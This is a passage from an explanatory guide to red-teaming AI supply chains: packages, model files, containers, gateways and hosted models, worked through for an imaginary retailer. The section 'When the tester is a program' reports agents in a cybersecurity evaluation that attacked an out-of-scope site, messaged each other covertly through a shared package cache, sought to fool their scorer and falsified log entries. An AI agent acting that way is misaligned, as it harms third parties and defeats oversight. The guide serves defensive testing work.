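# Red teaming of AI supply chains: how to test dependencies, containers and third-party components in AI deployments

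## What an AI deployment is built from and what a supply-chain test looks for

An AI supply chain is everything an AI deployment takes from outside the organization that runs it: software packages, model files, datasets, container images, servers, tools and hosted services. Most organizations write only a small part of what they deploy. They download a model another company trained, load it with a server program an open-source project maintains, and connect it to their own records through more third-party software. An attacker who cannot get into the organization directly may get in through one of these parts if its maker left a flaw in it or somebody tampered with it before it reached the organization.

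Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission, using a real attacker's methods, to see whether an agreed harmful outcome is possible. In a supply-chain exercise, the testers start with the third-party components. They may put a harmless package in a test registry and check whether the company's build machines install it. Or the company may give them control of one program at the outset, known as an assumed breach, to see how far they can get from there. Instead of real malware, they use canaries, which are harmless marker files, packages or credentials whose use shows that an attack path works.

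### One deployment, layer by layer

The example throughout is an imaginary online furniture retailer whose support assistant answers customers' questions, looks up their orders and issues small refunds. The retailer uses an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone may download, from a public model hub. An inference server, the program that loads the model and answers requests to it, runs the model on rented graphics processors (GPUs). Every program in the deployment, including the inference server, is packaged in a container, which runs in partial isolation but shares the kernel, or core, of the host machine's operating system. Kubernetes, an open-source system for managing containers across a cluster of machines, assigns each container to a machine.

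A customer's message first reaches an agent framework, the software that manages the exchange between model, data and tools. The framework searches a document store for relevant passages and combines them with the message in a prompt. It sends the prompt to a gateway, which forwards it to the retailer's own inference server or, during busy hours, to one of two commercial model providers. The gateway holds the secret keys for both providers. If the model's answer contains a request for an action, the framework passes the request to one of three tool servers: one looks up orders, one issues refunds, and a helpdesk server opens tickets and sends email. The gateway, framework and tool servers make up the orchestration layer.

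Each of these parts is a component, something separately supplied that the retailer can name, version and replace.

| Layer | Who supplies it | What it can execute | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software packages | Open-source maintainers, through a public package registry | Code at installation, and again whenever a program imports them | Whatever the importing program can reach |
| Model file | The model's developer, or someone who uploaded a copy | In some formats, code at loading time | The inference server's memory, files and credentials |
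| Inference server | An open-source project | Its own code on the GPU machines | Every prompt and answer it handles, and the stored models |
| Container images and cluster | Image publishers, the GPU vendor, the cloud provider | Any program in an image; the cluster software can also start new containers | The shared kernel, and the cluster's secrets where permissions allow |
| Document store | A database project; staff and customers write the text | Its own code; the stored text enters the model's prompt | Manuals, return rules, old support tickets |
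| Gateway | An open-source project | Its own code, on every request | Both providers' keys and all model traffic |
| Agent framework and tool servers | Open-source projects and software vendors | The actions that the model requests | Customer orders, refunds, outgoing email |
| Hosted models | Two commercial providers | Code on the providers' own machines | The prompts that the gateway sends out |

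Some of these layers have several parts. A model file consists of the stored weights and the configuration, templates and code shipped with them, and an attacker can use most of these. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) includes adapters and tokenizers in the supply chain. Adapters are small add-on weight files that can change a model's behavior without changing the base weights. Tokenizers split text into the pieces that a model reads, and a manipulated tokenizer can change how a dangerous string is split.

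A dependency is a package that another program needs, and a transitive dependency is one that another dependency needs. The retailer may therefore run code whose name nobody on its staff has read. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traced 180 publicly known flaws through the packages around language models. The average flaw affected 8.3 packages at the first layer of the dependency tree, 142.1 at the second and 237.8 at the third.

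The damage a compromise can do depends on where the component sits. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the set of data, credentials and systems that an intruder can reach from it. Suppose a small text-parsing package turns out to be malicious. If only the document store's import job loads it, the intruder can read manuals and old tickets. If the gateway loads it, the code runs in a process that holds both providers' keys and handles all model traffic, so the intruder can copy conversations and run up bills in the retailer's name.

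### The official list of risks

The closest thing to an official list is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), guidance that Australia's cyber security agency first issued alone, in October 2025. It reissued the text in March 2026 with seven partner agencies, from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies sort the risks by component:

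- Data: poor or biased data, deliberate poisoning, and exposure of the training data through the finished model.
- Models: malicious code in the saved file, poisoned weights (including backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears), malware hidden inside the weights, and inputs that someone has built to fool the model.
- Software: flaws in libraries and tools, and packages whose names imitate well-known ones.
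- Infrastructure and hardware: mostly the risks of any computer system, plus the drivers and firmware of AI accelerators.
- Third-party services: a provider's own suppliers, a security incident at the provider, and resources that it shares among customers.

Each risk comes with a question to put to a supplier, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" A supplier might reply that it compares the file's checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, with the published one. The Australian Signals Directorate itself points out the limit of this check when discussing data, and refers readers back to that passage for models. A matching checksum proves that the copy is the same as the source, but not that the source was unaltered before publication. A tester can go further by replacing the retailer's model file with a marked copy in a staging environment and checking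 whether anything blocks it from loading.

For a deployment like the retailer's, the list is too broad because it includes biased data, a quality problem that can arise without an attacker. It also gives too little attention to tool servers and agent frameworks, which have no heading of their own; the agencies tell readers to look elsewhere for specific advice on agents. The 2026 survey is more useful there because it includes plug-ins, tool manifests (the files that describe a tool to a model) and agent skills among the routes an attacker can use.

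### Four kinds of check, and the question each answers

A vulnerability scan finds components with known flaws. The scanner compares an inventory of the deployment's components with public records of flaws, each of which has a CVE identifier. Ideally, the inventory is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of components and how they depend on each other. If the retailer runs an outdated inference server with a published flaw, the scan will probably catch it. But it will miss a tampered release for which nobody has yet filed a record, such as the compromised versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, in the first hours.

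A penetration tester checks whether an attacker can exploit a system's weaknesses. For the retailer, the tester would try the flaw against the inference server as configured, and might find that the network blocks every route to it.

A red team exercise starts from a specific harm. For example, testers might ask whether an outsider could issue themselves refunds through a component the organization installed, and whether the organization would notice. The inference server's flaw may be one step in that attack, or it may not matter. The results also include how the security staff respond.

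A supplier questionnaire records what the supplier claims to do. It is often the only check available for a hosted model, because the retailer has no right to attack the provider's machines. A good exercise tests the claims that the retailer can check on its own side, such as whether a revoked key stops working.

Much of what people call AI red teaming consists of sending a model hostile prompts to make it break its rules, leak data or produce harmful text. That work is necessary, but it doesn't test the supply chain, and a model that refuses every such prompt can still run on a server that an attacker controls. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, warns buyers about superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings in *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*. Prompt testers report success rates because a prompt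 that fails once may succeed on the fifteenth try, while supply-chain testers can report yes-or-no results, such as whether a canary package ran on the build machine.

### Where the work falls in OWASP's four phases

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides a full test into four phases. The model phase covers the model's alignment, robustness and bias. The implementation phase covers the guardrails around the model and the documents it retrieves. The system phase covers the deployed components other than the model, including the supply chain and the infrastructure that hosts models and stores data. The runtime phase covers people, agents and business processes.

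Most of a supply-chain exercise therefore belongs to the system phase, but OWASP places some of it in other phases. A model's provenance (where it came from and who handled it) and malware in model files come under the model phase. Tool and plug-in security comes under implementation, and "Supply Chain and Dependency Attacks" appears again among the agent tasks at runtime. A team that contracts for the system phase alone may leave the retailer's downloaded weights untested because each side assumes the other is testing them.

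The OWASP guide does not give instructions for doing the work. Its supply-chain checklist has eight entries of a few words each, including dependency integrity, update mechanisms, deployment pipelines and container images, and OWASP describes its lists as techniques rather than full methodologies. A newer manual is organized by the eight phases of an engagement, from planning to remediation. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, the draft was open for public comment in July 2026. In advice that applies directly to supply-chain work, OWASP suggests in the older guide that, for systems deeply integrated into business processes, a test that assumes a breach or gives testers partial inside knowledge may reveal more than an outside test with no inside knowledge.

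### What published flaws look like

The best evidence on how much of this calls for new skills comes from *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied GitHub Security Advisories, which are public notices of flaws in open-source packages. A notice gives the affected versions, the severity and one or more codes from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of kinds of programming error. A keyword search over January 2025 to January 2026 found 295 advisories on 133 packages. The researchers reviewed each package by hand and excluded 33 that had little to do with language models, which left 260 advisories. They drew 100 of these at random, and two of the researchers independently labeled each one with the categories of OWASP's 2025 list of ten risks for language-model applications. One advisory could carry several labels.

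The labelers agreed well. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that works better when most labels are rare, was 0.95.

The researchers found no weakness class specific to language models. Code injection was the most common weakness, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. In an injection flaw, a program lets an outsider's text run as code or as a command. Deserialization rebuilds objects in memory from a stored file or message, which in some formats can run code. Counting weakness codes is unlikely to reveal a new kind of error, because maintainers pick the codes from an existing catalogue, but the close reading of the 100 advisories found none either. For roughly one advisory in five, no fix existed when the researchers collected the data,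 so a retailer that installs every patch on the day it appears would still have run software with those flaws.

Of the 100 labeled advisories, 44 carried the supply-chain label, more than any other. The 100 were sampled from 260, so the sampling error is about eight percentage points either way. Every advisory in the set concerns a package that other people install, so from the retailer's side all 100 are supply-chain flaws. The labelers applied the label to the 44 in which they judged a dependency, model or tool to be a main route of exposure. The most common weaknesses among those 44 were operating-system command injection (nine cases) and missing authentication (six), both of which any competent application tester knows how to look for.

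Such a tester will not find the model's part in the attack described in the advisory. Shifat and colleagues give the example of spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to a text-processing library. Its advisory is correctly labelled as code injection, but the structured fields don't show that the flaw is reached through prompt templates. Their published counts imply that 29 of the 100 cases carry at least one of three labels that point to the model's involvement: prompt injection (text that a model wrongly obeys as an instruction), careless handling of the model's output, and excessive authority to act.

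*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) found a far smaller share. Five researchers traced 2,888 records of flaws in 230 open-source AI components by hand, and only 41 (1.4%) needed a language model to take part in the attack. The shares probably differ because the first study started from advisories that mention language models, while this one started from every recorded flaw in a long list of components and left out cases with insufficient evidence. By either count, most flaws are ordinary ones. The 41 are still worth testing for, since about half are rated "critical", the highest severity, and in 20 of them the program runs code or an expression that the model wrote.

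Ma and colleagues' method for sorting the records also suits a live test. They identified the input that an attacker controls, traced it through model output, tool calls and program logic to the vulnerable operation, and then decided whether the attack needed the model. Suppose the retailer's refund server pastes an order number into a system command. The attacker controls the chat message, the model copies part of it into the order number, and the server runs the resulting command. An advisory for the refund server would record only the command injection.

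Testers can check the two halves of that path separately. First they send a harmless marker command directly to the refund server, without the model, to find out whether the flaw exists. Then they try to get the same marker to the server through the chat window and count how often it arrives. If it never arrives in 50 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Even then, the flaw remains open to any other component that can call the refund server.

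## Setting the scope and the rules of the exercise

A competent team could spend a month on the refund server alone, so the retailer has to decide beforehand what the testers are looking for, where they may look and when they must stop. Each decision narrows the next, so these points are easiest to settle in a fixed order: the harmful outcome, the components in scope, the starting position, the testers' knowledge, the environment, the time and the stop conditions.

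### From a harmful outcome to a list of components

OWASP recommends first choosing the application, based on how critical it is and what it can do, and then defining the intended result of the exercise. Its examples include theft of critical data and unintended behavior in an important business process. The retailer has only one assistant, so it can start by defining the result.

| Harmful outcome | Proof that the team reached it | Components on the route |
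|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the model providers' keys | The testers read back the value of a canary key that sits beside the real ones | Gateway, its packages and container image, the machines that build the image, cluster accounts that can read stored secrets |
| Customers receive altered answers | A marker sentence appears in an answer to a test customer | Model file, inference server, document store, agent framework, gateway |
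| An outsider controls the cluster | The testers start an empty, labelled container with administrator rights | Container images, cluster permissions, GPU drivers, anything that holds a cluster credential |

The proof matters as much as the outcome. If the retailer only asks a team to "test the AI supply chain", no result can count as success or failure, and the team will probably report whatever it finds first.

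Testers list the components in scope by working backward from the target and asking what could read, replace or start it. The gateway holds the provider keys, so the list includes its packages and the build machines that install them. The document store is left out because nothing in it can read the keys. People tend to forget build machines, which are not part of the running assistant. OWASP repeats advice from NIST, the US standards agency, to consider the stage of a system's life at which a risk arises as well as the part of the system it affects.

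### Where the testers start and what they know

Testers who start as outsiders have only a web browser and public information. That is enough to answer questions about exposure, such as whether the inference server answers requests from the internet, usually within a day or two. It is a poor start for most other supply-chain questions. One reason is OWASP's reservation about such black-box tests of deeply integrated systems. Another is that a real attacker might begin by taking over a maintainer's account or a supplier's build server, which the testers have no legal right to touch. They cannot test what comes after that step unless someone gives them its result.

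Time also limits what the team can test. If stealing the keys takes three steps, and the team has an even chance of completing each one in the days available, it will reach the third step in only one exercise out of four. The other three exercises won't test the defences at that step.

An assumed breach skips the early steps of an attack. The retailer might give the team a command line inside the gateway's container, as though a malicious update had just arrived there, and the team finds out what an intruder could reach. The test doesn't measure how likely such an update is. A manager who reads that the testers had the keys within an hour should also read that the retailer gave them access to the container.

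In gray-box, or partial-knowledge, testing, the team gets the network plan, the component list and some configuration files, but no access to the systems. This approach works well for a narrow question, such as whether the build machines would take a package from the public registry when a private one has the same name. Much of the retailer's software is open source, so a patient attacker could work out a good part of what is in these documents anyway.

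A team can also start outside and get help later. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets out how certain banks and other financial firms must test their defenses, calls such help a "leg-up". It may be information or access, and the testers must list the possible leg-ups, with deadlines, in their plan. The retailer could give the team two days to get in from outside and hand over a container on the third morning if the team hasn't succeeded.

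The retailer must also decide how much to tell its own staff. In the European tests, a small "control team" runs the exercise without the defenders' knowledge, because staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual, as the European Commission explains. The retailer can't keep everything secret, because its engineers have to help set up the tests of single layers. It can tell them about those tests but share the date and route of the final attack scenario with only three people.

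### The environment and the time

Staging is a separate copy of the deployment for tests. Testers can crash it or load altered model files into it without harming customers, but the results apply to production only to the extent that the copy matches it. For prompt-injection tests, the OWASP AI Exchange's online guide *AI security testing* advises using the same model versions, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. This advice also holds for supply-chain tests, where permissions deserve the closest look because engineers may have loosened them in staging for convenience. The guide also advises confirming that each control works under normal conditions before attacking it. If nobody ever switched on the signature check for model files, a marked file that loads doesn't show that an attacker can beat the check.

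The European rules require tests on live systems, which the European Commission warns can cause crashes, outages, damage to critical systems, and the loss, alteration or disclosure of data. To limit these risks, the retailer can run any test that changes data or might crash a program in staging, and use production only for harmless checks, such as whether using a canary key raises an alert that somebody reads.

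The active phase of a European test lasts at least 12 weeks, and an outside team has at least three members. Three people working full time for 12 weeks would provide 180 tester-days, though the regulation doesn't fix their hours. The retailer has 20 tester-days, which is too few to imitate a patient, well-funded attacker. This is another reason to start some of the tests from an assumed breach.

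### Permission, component by component

The retailer can authorize attacks only on what it owns or controls. A single request to its assistant may pass through systems owned by five companies, so the team needs to know who can authorize testing of each component.

| Component | Who must consent | What the team may do | Where it must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source packages, inference server, gateway, agent framework | The retailer, for its own copies | Attack those copies on the retailer's machines | The projects' websites, build servers and maintainers' accounts |
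| Downloaded model file | The retailer | Alter a copy and try to load it in staging | Uploading the altered copy anywhere public |
| Public package registry, model hub | Their operators | Download files as any user would | Uploading test malware or probing the site |
| Rented machines and cluster | The cloud company, often through a published policy | Attack the retailer's own account and containers | The provider's systems and other customers |
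| Hosted models | The two providers | Test the retailer's own keys, spending limits and logs | Attacks on the providers' machines |
| Outside helpdesk service | Its vendor | Attack the retailer's own tool server that calls it | The vendor's service |

No exercise justifies putting test malware in a public registry. Outsiders' package managers could download it, and copies may survive in mirrors and caches after the team deletes the original. Even a harmless canary package belongs in a private registry, because if it ran on an outsider's machine, the team would be running code there without permission.

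The large cloud companies let customers test what they rent. Google doesn't require customers to announce a penetration test, but they must make sure that it affects only their own projects, according to its *Cloud Security FAQ*. Microsoft dropped its approval requirement for its Azure cloud in June 2017. Amazon Web Services (AWS) waives approval for a list of services, according to its *Vulnerability Reporting* page. This permission covers only the customer's own account, and guidance on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, rules out security assessments of AWS services themselves. Microsoft and AWS let only approved partners run simulated denial-of-service attacks, which deliberately overload a system with traffic.

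A general policy can have exceptions that a team would not guess. Under AWS's *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer*, customers may not run any penetration test on that contact-center service. If the retailer's helpdesk ran on it, the team could attack the tool server that calls the helpdesk but not the helpdesk itself. Permission can also depend on the region. In China, Microsoft Azure requires advance approval and at least seven days' notice for tests that need neither elsewhere. The scope should therefore name the exact service and region, and someone should reread the policy in the week before the test.

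Microsoft has published rules that also cover its AI services. It encourages testers to try to break out of shared containers on services such as Azure Functions, provided they stop as soon as they succeed and report the escape. It also encourages attempts to bypass the restrictions on AI systems. It forbids extracting model weights or training data without permission, and using other people's credentials, even ones that have leaked publicly. Once testers have proved a flaw in Microsoft's own systems, they may not explore the network, collect secrets or move to another machine. If a team's agreed outcome is control of a cluster, an escape into Microsoft's systems ends that part of the exercise, and the remaining steps have to take place on machines the retailer runs itself. GitHub, where many build pipelines run, belongs to Microsoft but has its own process.

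For hosted models, the team may find only a policy that the provider wrote for outside researchers. OpenAI's disclosure policy explains how to request authorization and what testing is in scope. Its bug bounty page also promises safe harbor, generally a commitment not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules in good faith. Microsoft makes a similar offer to good-faith testers. Such a promise binds only the company that makes it. OpenAI's safety bounty requires anyone testing risks around the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, to comply with the terms of every third party involved.

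Outside testers also need the retailer's written permission. Microsoft will not grant it on a customer's behalf, and its automated abuse detection sometimes flags legitimate tests. The permission letter should list the test dates, account names and source addresses, and the team should keep it at hand because a quick reply to an abuse notice may save a day of testing.

### How European financial firms bring in their suppliers

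The European rules do not apply to the retailer, but they explicitly address a problem it shares, which is how to test a supplier that has other customers. The main provision is Article 26 of the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022). It requires financial firms that the authorities select to undergo threat-led penetration testing (TLPT) at least every three years. This is a covert attack on live systems, based on intelligence about the attackers likely to target that firm.

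The firm must identify every system behind its critical functions, including those it has outsourced. A hosted model that a bank relied on for such a function would go on the list. When a supplier is in scope, the firm must secure its participation and remains fully responsible for compliance. Supplier staff can sit on the control team, but those who defend the systems count as defenders, so they must not know about the test.

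A cloud company might reasonably object that a test attack on its systems for one bank would endanger customers outside the financial sector. The law provides pooled testing for that case. The supplier hires the outside tester, several financial firms take part, and one of them directs the work. Under the European Commission's regulation, at least one scenario in a pooled test must include the supplier's underlying systems. This gives the firms evidence about systems that none of them could lawfully have attacked alone.

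A furniture retailer has no such law to rely on. When it renews a contract, it can ask for the right to test its own account, a named contact during tests and a summary of the provider's latest independent test, though a small customer may get only the summary. It can also copy the European scope document for free. In that document, a financial firm must state why each critical function is in or out of scope, and it lists the supporting systems and their suppliers for those in scope.

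### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are the written instructions that testers follow during the exercise. OWASP lists the usual headings, including authorization, data logging, communication and data disposal. A supply-chain exercise needs extra detail under these headings.

A canary should do one visible thing and nothing else. A canary package might send the machine's name, the time and an exercise number to a server the team controls. It should not read files, survive a restart or download anything. The European Commission also expects testers to have "scope and date kill switches". In a canary, these can be a few lines of code that make it quit if the machine's name is not on the list of machines in scope or the exercise has ended. Packages and images need this protection because caches and automated builds copy them to places the team did not expect.

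Testers should expect to find real secrets, such as a forgotten key in a configuration file. They should record where the key was and what kind it is, without trying it, and phone the retailer's contact, who replaces it. If a later step depends on one of the retailer's own credentials, the retailer can authorize its use in writing, but it can't do so for a credential that belongs to somebody else. At the end, the testers securely delete every secret they collected and tell the retailer which accounts it came from, as the European rules also require. If a tester opens data by accident, Microsoft's rule works well anywhere: stop, notify the owner, delete the data and acknowledge it in the report.

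Rented GPU machines may also serve other customers, so the team should avoid flooding any shared machine with requests or random input. If a container escape exposes another customer's files, the testers stop, copy nothing and call the provider.

Each party needs a contact who can be reached by phone during testing. One of these contacts handles deconfliction, telling the testers' activity apart from a real intruder's. Suppose the retailer's security staff notice an unknown package on a build machine at 3 p.m. The contact checks the testers' log for that machine and time. If the package is logged, the exercise can continue, and the staff get credit for spotting it. Otherwise, the retailer may have a real incident, and the exercise stops.

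The other stop conditions should be just as concrete. In the European tests, the leader of the control team may suspend a test when it threatens data, assets or critical services. For the retailer, the testers would stop if they saw a real customer's record, entered a system outside the scope, or made the live assistant unavailable for more than five minutes. Anyone on the contact list can also stop the test without giving a reason.

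From the first day, the team keeps a ledger for cleanup that lists every canary, account and altered file, and where the team put it. The team needs to confirm the removal of every entry. Backups are easy to overlook, and the European rules mention them specifically. A backup made during the exercise may contain a test package, which would return if someone restored the backup months later. Cached container images and model files on GPU machines can also bring test material back.

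### When the tester is a program

AI agents now do part of this work, and they make scoping harder because they act quickly and may not respect a limit that exists only in writing. In the clearest case, in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a public hub for AI models that was not part of the test. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and left much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable", so the report's figures are approximate.

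OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but all of them could install software through the same internal package repository, which did not separate its users. Some agents noticed traces of others' downloads and began leaving messages in the repository's cache, which required only permission to install packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognized that the attack was out of scope.

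The retailer needs a firewall that blocks every address outside the exercise's scope and that the agents can't change, because a list of forbidden targets in an agent's instructions doesn't limit its network access. An agent that tests package installation needs a registry, so the team should give each agent a private one rather than a shared one, and destroy it afterward. Before the exercise, a human tester should try to pass a message from one agent's environment to another's.

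The halt order must work even if the agent does not comply. One person on duty should be able to cut the network, cancel the credentials and stop the agent's containers, and should practice doing so against a clock. An agent that sends ten requests a second will send 9,000 more if it takes 15 minutes to reach someone with the authority to stop it, and 600 if it takes one minute. Twenty such agents would send 180,000 and 12,000 respectively.

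Logs should be kept on a system where the agents can only append entries. METR found falsified entries, all on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The instructions should also say that "no route found" is a complete answer. If a deployment is well defended, the task may be impossible, and an agent that gets credit only for success has a reason to look for a route outside the scope.

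### A one-page scope for the retailer

With 20 tester-days, meaning two testers for two working weeks, the retailer can afford two of the three outcomes. Its page might read:

- Outcomes: theft of the providers' keys; altered answers to customers.
- Proof: the value of the canary key; the marker sentence in a test customer's chat.
- In scope: staging copies of everything the retailer runs itself, and the build pipeline. In production, only checks on alerts.
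- Out of scope: both model providers, the model hub, public registries, the helpdesk vendor, other customers of the cloud company, and real customers' accounts.
- Starting position: outside for the exposure check, then a command line in the inference server's container, then one in the gateway's.
- Knowledge: the testers get the network plan and component list. Engineers know about the layer tests, and three people know about the final scenarios.
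- Automated testers: two agents at most, behind the firewall, with a person watching.
- Stop conditions and contacts: as in the rules of engagement, with phone numbers.

The days then go to the layers. The last two columns show one way to cut the budget to 10.

| Work | 20 days | 10 days | What the cut leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up, halt drill, check of normal controls | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
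| Listing what runs, with a look from outside | 2 | 1 | Components away from the route to the keys |
| Packages and build pipeline | 3 | 2 | Packages that the gateway doesn't load |
| Model file | 2 | 0 | Whether an altered copy loads, and whether loading it runs code |
| Inference server | 2 | 0 | Flaws that would let an outsider in |
| Containers, GPUs and cluster | 3 | 2 | GPU drivers, and escapes from a container to its host |
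| Gateway | 2 | 2 | Nothing |
| Agent framework, document store, tool servers | 2 | 0 | Refunds, outgoing email, planted text in documents |
| Final scenarios | 2 | 1 | The altered-answers scenario |
| Cleanup and report | 1 | 1 | Nothing |

The cut drops one outcome entirely because halving every row, though it looks fairer, might leave the team with a few isolated flaws and no time to follow one as far as the keys. If the team then found nothing, nobody could tell whether the defenses had held or the time had run out.

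An assumed breach makes up for a little of what the shorter exercise leaves out. The testers have no time to look for a way into the inference server, but they can start inside its container and spend part of their cluster days checking whether they can reach the keys. If they can, the retailer has a serious finding, even without knowing how an intruder would get in.

The 10-day exercise can't support any conclusion about altered answers, even if it finds no problems. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends setting the minimum coverage of each layer beforehand and treats gaps in that coverage as findings. The retailer's report would therefore list the model file as untested and give the budget as the reason. Whoever approves the cut should see that list before the exercise starts, while a layer can still be swapped back in.

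## Listing the components that actually run

Under the retailer's scope, the testers have two of their 20 days to list what runs. The retailer may hand over an SBOM on the first morning, but it can contain only what the tool that generated it could detect. The testers therefore build their own inventory from what the source files declare, what the container images contain, and what the programs load, download and contact while they run. They then compare the three lists. A component that appears only at runtime has probably never had a security review.

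### What the source files declare

Developers name the packages they want in a manifest, often with a range such as "version 2 or later". The package manager picks an exact version of each package, including transitive dependencies, and records these versions in a lock file. Most SBOM tools rely heavily on these two files.

In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects that are popular on GitHub. They generated a fresh lock file for each project and measured what share of its packages each tool listed.

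| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 99% | 99% |
| Syft | 44% | 100% |
| Trivy | 33% | 84% |

The JavaScript figures are low mainly because Syft and Trivy, by design, often leave out development dependencies, the packages programmers use for building and testing but don't ship. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 production packages and none of the 4,930 development ones. That is reasonable for a list of what runs in production, but the testers also need the development packages because these run on the build machines, which an attacker could go through to reach the retailer's provider keys.

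When the researchers removed the lock files, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. A vulnerability scan of an empty SBOM finds no flaws, so a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that the software has no vulnerabilities. When an SBOM lacks a package's version number, later tools must either report too many flaws or ignore the package, according to *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of the SBOMs that GitHub generates automatically.

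*Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) tested five tools that list software components on programs in six languages, including Python, which much AI software uses. The researchers wrote two small packages and added them to the programs by several routes, so they knew what a correct list would contain. They ran the tools on 45 such tests with default settings. The tools found most of the packages that a package manager had installed, but for Python programs, two of them, Syft and Trivy, listed only packages with an exact version number. An earlier study that the paper cites found exact versions in only 46% of Python requirements files.

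No tool found a source file that the researchers had copied into a program. This matters for inference servers, where copied code can spread a flaw from one project to another. The tools also missed most of the code that programs loaded while running. Because the tools largely missed the same code, running a second one is a weak check on the first.

### What the images contain

An image scan adds the operating-system packages and whatever else the build put in the container. But scanners mostly look for package records inside the image, so they may miss a program that someone downloaded with a script or copied in by hand.

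*Software Dark Matter* (Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias, 2026) examined Debian- and Ubuntu-based images from the 5,000 most downloaded on Docker Hub, a public image store. On average, the researchers could not match 30% of an image's files to any package. The median was 21%, and every image had some unmatched files. These are percentages of files, not components, and many of the unmatched files were harmless. The researchers then kept only files that the image's startup program could reach or that looked like keys or passwords. That left about 1% of all files, few enough to review by hand.

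The filter exposed serious flaws. For example, one image for Jenkins, a popular build server, contained ready-made secret keys. Every container started from that image had the same keys, which an attacker could use to impersonate a build machine. Reddypalle and colleagues also cite a study by Kawaguchi and colleagues of more than 3,500 images. About half of the images included software installed by hand, and prominent SBOM tools missed 30% to 70% of these installations.

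The testers should scan the images that the cluster is running, which may differ from the newest ones in the retailer's image store. An image's digest, a checksum of its contents, always identifies the same image, while a label such as "latest" can point to a different one every week.

Testers should also check that the vulnerability scanner reads the whole SBOM. *SBOMproof* (Di Francesco, 2025) found incompatibilities between container SBOM tools that prevent reliable detection of vulnerabilities when one tool reads another's output. If the SBOM lists 400 components and the scanner reports reading 310, testers need to find the other 90 before trusting the result.

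### What the system loads, fetches and contacts

For the third view, the testers restart each container in staging and record the files it opens, the programs it starts and the addresses it contacts. They have to record from startup because an inference server may download its model then and not contact the model hub again for weeks.

On Linux, testers can use eBPF, a facility for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel. *Bomfather* (2025) uses it to find dependencies missing from declared lists, including packages that a build installs, uses and then deletes. According to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026), Kawaguchi and colleagues also monitor container images as they run and build an SBOM from what the images load.

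This view includes only what runs during the recording. The testers therefore need a script that uses every function: a product question, an order lookup, a refund, a helpdesk ticket, a switch to each commercial model provider, and the nightly job that imports documents. Even then, a component that doesn't appear may just not have run. With Java programs, testers may also have to trace code back to its package themselves, because a running program no longer carries the information that identifies its packages (*Classport*, 2025).

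Most of production is outside the testers' scope, so the retailer's engineers export its list of running containers, the gateway's settings and a month of outgoing connection records. Public records of domain names and certificates may also reveal a forgotten test server.

The table shows where to look for components that the first two views often miss.

| Component | Why the first two views miss it | Where to look |
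|---|---|---|
| Copied source code | It has no package record | The source, by comparing it with well-known projects |
| Model downloaded at startup | It arrives after the build | Download logs and the inference server's cache |
| Chat template, which turns a conversation into the text a model reads | It usually comes with the model | The model's folder, or inside the weights file in some formats |
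| Code shipped with a model | It also comes with the model | The model's folder, and the server setting that lets such code run |
| GPU driver | It runs on the host machine | The host's list of loaded drivers |
| Sidecar, a helper container that runs beside a program | The cluster may add it automatically | The cluster's list of running containers |
| Hosted model or other service | Its code runs on someone else's machines | Outgoing connections, gateway settings and invoices |
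| Tool server that staff installed unannounced | Nobody recorded it | The agent framework's tool list, staff laptops and outgoing connections |

Copied code is the hardest of these components to find because it runs as part of the program that contains it, so even the runtime view doesn't show it separately. Asking the developers what code they copied may be quicker than any scan.

### Matching the lists

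Different tools can record the same component's name and version differently. In one project that Prado and colleagues examined, cdxgen and Trivy listed a package under its alias, "react-dom", while Syft used its real name, "@hot-loader/react-dom". In another, the three tools gave a package's version as a number, a 40-character code and a web address. Testers have to reconcile these differences first, using file hashes (checksums) where names aren't enough to identify a component.

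The remaining differences are leads to follow:

- Declared, but not in any image: usually a development package. The testers check whether the build machines install it.
- In an image, but never loaded: the retailer may be able to remove it. Until then, an intruder in the container could still use it.
- Running, but neither declared nor in an image: the testers start here.

Suppose the recording shows the agent framework contacting an address that nobody recognizes. The address belongs to a translation service that a support manager connected in the spring, and every customer message in a foreign language goes there. The retailer never vetted this supplier. The testers add the service to the map and ask who can authorize tests of the connection.

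### What the official minimum lists require

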